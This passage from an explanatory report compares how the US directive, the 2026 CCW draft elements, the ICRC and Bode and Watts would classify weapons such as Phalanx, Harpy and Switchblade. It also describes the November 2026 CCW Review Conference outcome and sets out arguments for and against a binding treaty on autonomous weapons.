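| Case | US directive (2023) | Elements of September 2026 | ICRC | Bode and Watts |
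|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx in automatic mode | autonomous; exempt from senior review when defending a crewed ship or staffed base | covered; probably acceptable at sea | allowed within limits | fails against the fastest missiles, because the operator cannot question the target |
| Patriot in automatic mode | autonomous; exempt when defending a base, unclear for a wider area | covered; harder to justify near airliners | allowed only if limits keep civilian aircraft safe | fails in crowded airspace if the crew has too little time or information |
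| Harpy | autonomous; needs senior review | covered when it seeks a class of radar | suitable target, but supervision is missing | fails, because nobody assesses the specific target |
| Switchblade | semi-autonomous; no senior review | outside, if its software cannot select targets | outside the special rules | acceptable if the operator has time to judge |
| Munition that recognises and attacks people | autonomous; needs senior review but not banned | covered; no specific ban in the draft | banned | banned |
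| Drone that follows a chosen target after losing its link | semi-autonomous | probably outside, if it keeps to the same target | probably outside the special rules | a person chose the target, but nobody can abort; learned tracking may be banned |

The rules differ most over the munition that attacks people. The directive would let American officials approve one after review. The draft elements did not ban such munitions, and both Human Rights Watch and the ICRC asked for a ban to be added. Such a munition could still be illegal under the elements if it could not comply with the laws of war, but each government would first have to conclude that its own weapon could not comply.

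The Phalanx is the weapon that Bode and Watts's rules treat most severely compared with the other rules. A government that wants to keep the gun has little to fear from a treaty based on the ICRC's proposals, but more to fear from one that turns Bode and Watts's prerequisites into hard limits.

### Where the texts give no clear answer

A definition based on capability raises the question of whether it covers functions that are switched off or not yet installed. A Phalanx in manual mode can still fire by itself if someone changes the setting, so the elements probably cover it in both modes. It is less clear whether they cover a loitering munition whose maker has written target-selection software but has not installed it. If only installed software counts, an army could bring a whole stock of munitions under the definition with one update. If possible future software also counts, the definition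 could cover almost any armed drone with a camera and a good processor.

The line between a specific group and a class is also uncertain. Suppose planners photograph an air defence battery with three radars on a hillside and send a Harpy there an hour later. They have identified a particular formation, so the flight could fall outside the definition. If they send the same Harpy to search 1,000 square kilometres for any radar of that type, the flight falls within the definition. But in the first case, another battery of the same type may have moved to the hillside during that hour, and the Harpy could not distinguish it from the one in the photograph.

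None of the texts says how small an area or how short a flight has to be. The earlier invented example of a munition that hunts military trucks shows why a figure would be hard to agree on. Its software made 0.01 wrong matches per square kilometre per hour. If a treaty allowed an average of one wrong match in a hundred flights, the limit would be:

area × hours = 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1 square-kilometre-hour

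The munition could then search 4 square kilometres for 15 minutes. In a town with fifty times as many confusing vehicles per square kilometre, it could search the same area for 18 seconds. A fixed limit on area and time would be too loose in the town or too strict in the countryside. A limit on expected errors would adjust to both, but a commander would need to know the error rate for that town, and tests elsewhere might not reveal it.

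The draft elements required that someone be able to deactivate the weapon, but no one can do this by radio once an enemy has jammed the signal. A timer that disarms the munition after ten minutes might count as a substitute, since a person sets it, but it would not respond to changes at the target. If a drone only follows its chosen target, the period when no one can deactivate it lasts seconds. The HX-2, however, can search for targets and find them again without a continuous connection, according to its maker. If it loses sight of a vehicle behind a building and then picks up a similar one, the software has chosen the second vehicle, although the operator chose the first. Texts that depend on whether an operator selected "the target" do not specify what level of confidence the software must reach before treating the two vehicles as the same.

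### The Review Conference of November 2026

The experts left such questions to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026, and recommended that it endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 countries in favour of a treaty, while the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, citing the Guardian, put the number at over 100.

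Under the CCW's consensus rule, that was not enough. Early on 21 November the conference gave the expert group a new mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and to recommend in 2028 what legal form it should take. The conference president, Julien Thoni, explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations would not accept "negotiate". The group may recommend a binding protocol, but the mandate does not require it to.

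Russia had stated its position in September, at a preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the laws of war, but said each state should decide its form. It saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. LB.ua, again citing the Guardian, reported that Russia worked against stricter limits at the conference and dragged out the talks.

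The United States also opposed a mandate to negotiate binding rules, and prefers national guidelines. It has consistently opposed fixed phrases such as "meaningful human control", according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war institute at the West Point military academy. The United States accepts that people remain responsible and cannot hand that responsibility to a machine. Israel, the leading maker of loitering munitions, also opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press.

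Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, LB.ua reported, even though it relies heavily on drones and its digital minister has called attacks without a human in the loop inevitable. A treaty like the one the ICRC proposes would probably still let Ukraine use terminal guidance against targets its pilots had chosen, but would forbid drones that search a city for targets.

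Officials called the outcome a significant achievement, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said that the way to a binding instrument was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and, A News reported, pointed out that in October, in a UN General Assembly committee, 163 states had backed a resolution calling for negotiations. The Assembly decides by vote, so a single state could not block a treaty there, but Russia, the United States and Israel could decline to join it.

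### For and against binding rules

Supporters of a treaty say the existing duties are too general to settle how much control an operator needs. Austria warned in September of "a myriad of national approaches", and the different readings of the elements support that warning. If Turkey considers approval at launch sufficient and Austria does not, both can claim to comply while using the same munition in very different ways. National rules also don't bind foreign buyers, so a Pentagon directive does not apply to a foreign army that buys a Kargu-2.

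In a joint statement by Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots, published a few days before the conference, an Amnesty official also urged governments to act before autonomous weapons become entrenched in military practice (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Bode and Watts raise a similar concern that routine use makes a low standard seem normal. The history of air defence partly supports the case for acting early, since governments have sought to protect the automatic weapons they already own. They have less to protect with munitions that choose their own targets, so a strict rule should be easier to agree on now than in ten years.

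Opponents answer that the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks, and that a new rule would add little for states that obey them. They also argue that a fixed formula could forbid useful technology. For example, a rule requiring operators to be able to stop every attack until impact would prohibit terminal guidance under jamming, even where that guidance greatly reduces the number of drones that crash in the wrong place. This is a good argument against badly drafted rules, but the ICRC's proposal largely avoids the problem by focusing on weapons that select their own targets. The argument from existing law is weaker, because governments disagree about what that law requires of an operator when software selects the target.

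A more serious objection is that compliance would be hard to verify. An inspector can count missiles but can't tell from a drone's wreckage whether its software was allowed to choose a target, so a state that follows the rules could suspect that its enemy doesn't. States can also abandon limits they have accepted when they feel threatened. Most states gave up anti-personnel mines under the 1997 ban, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the danger from Russia.

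A treaty could reduce the problem by regulating features that leave evidence. It could require a working data link and a camera on any munition used near civilians, and a protected log that records whether a person or the software selected each target. Investigators could examine the data link and camera in wreckage, and sometimes recover the log. An army could still disable the log or refuse to release it. A shared requirement would also conflict with Russia's view that each state should choose its own form of control, and Russia's opposition is enough to keep it out of any CCW instrument.
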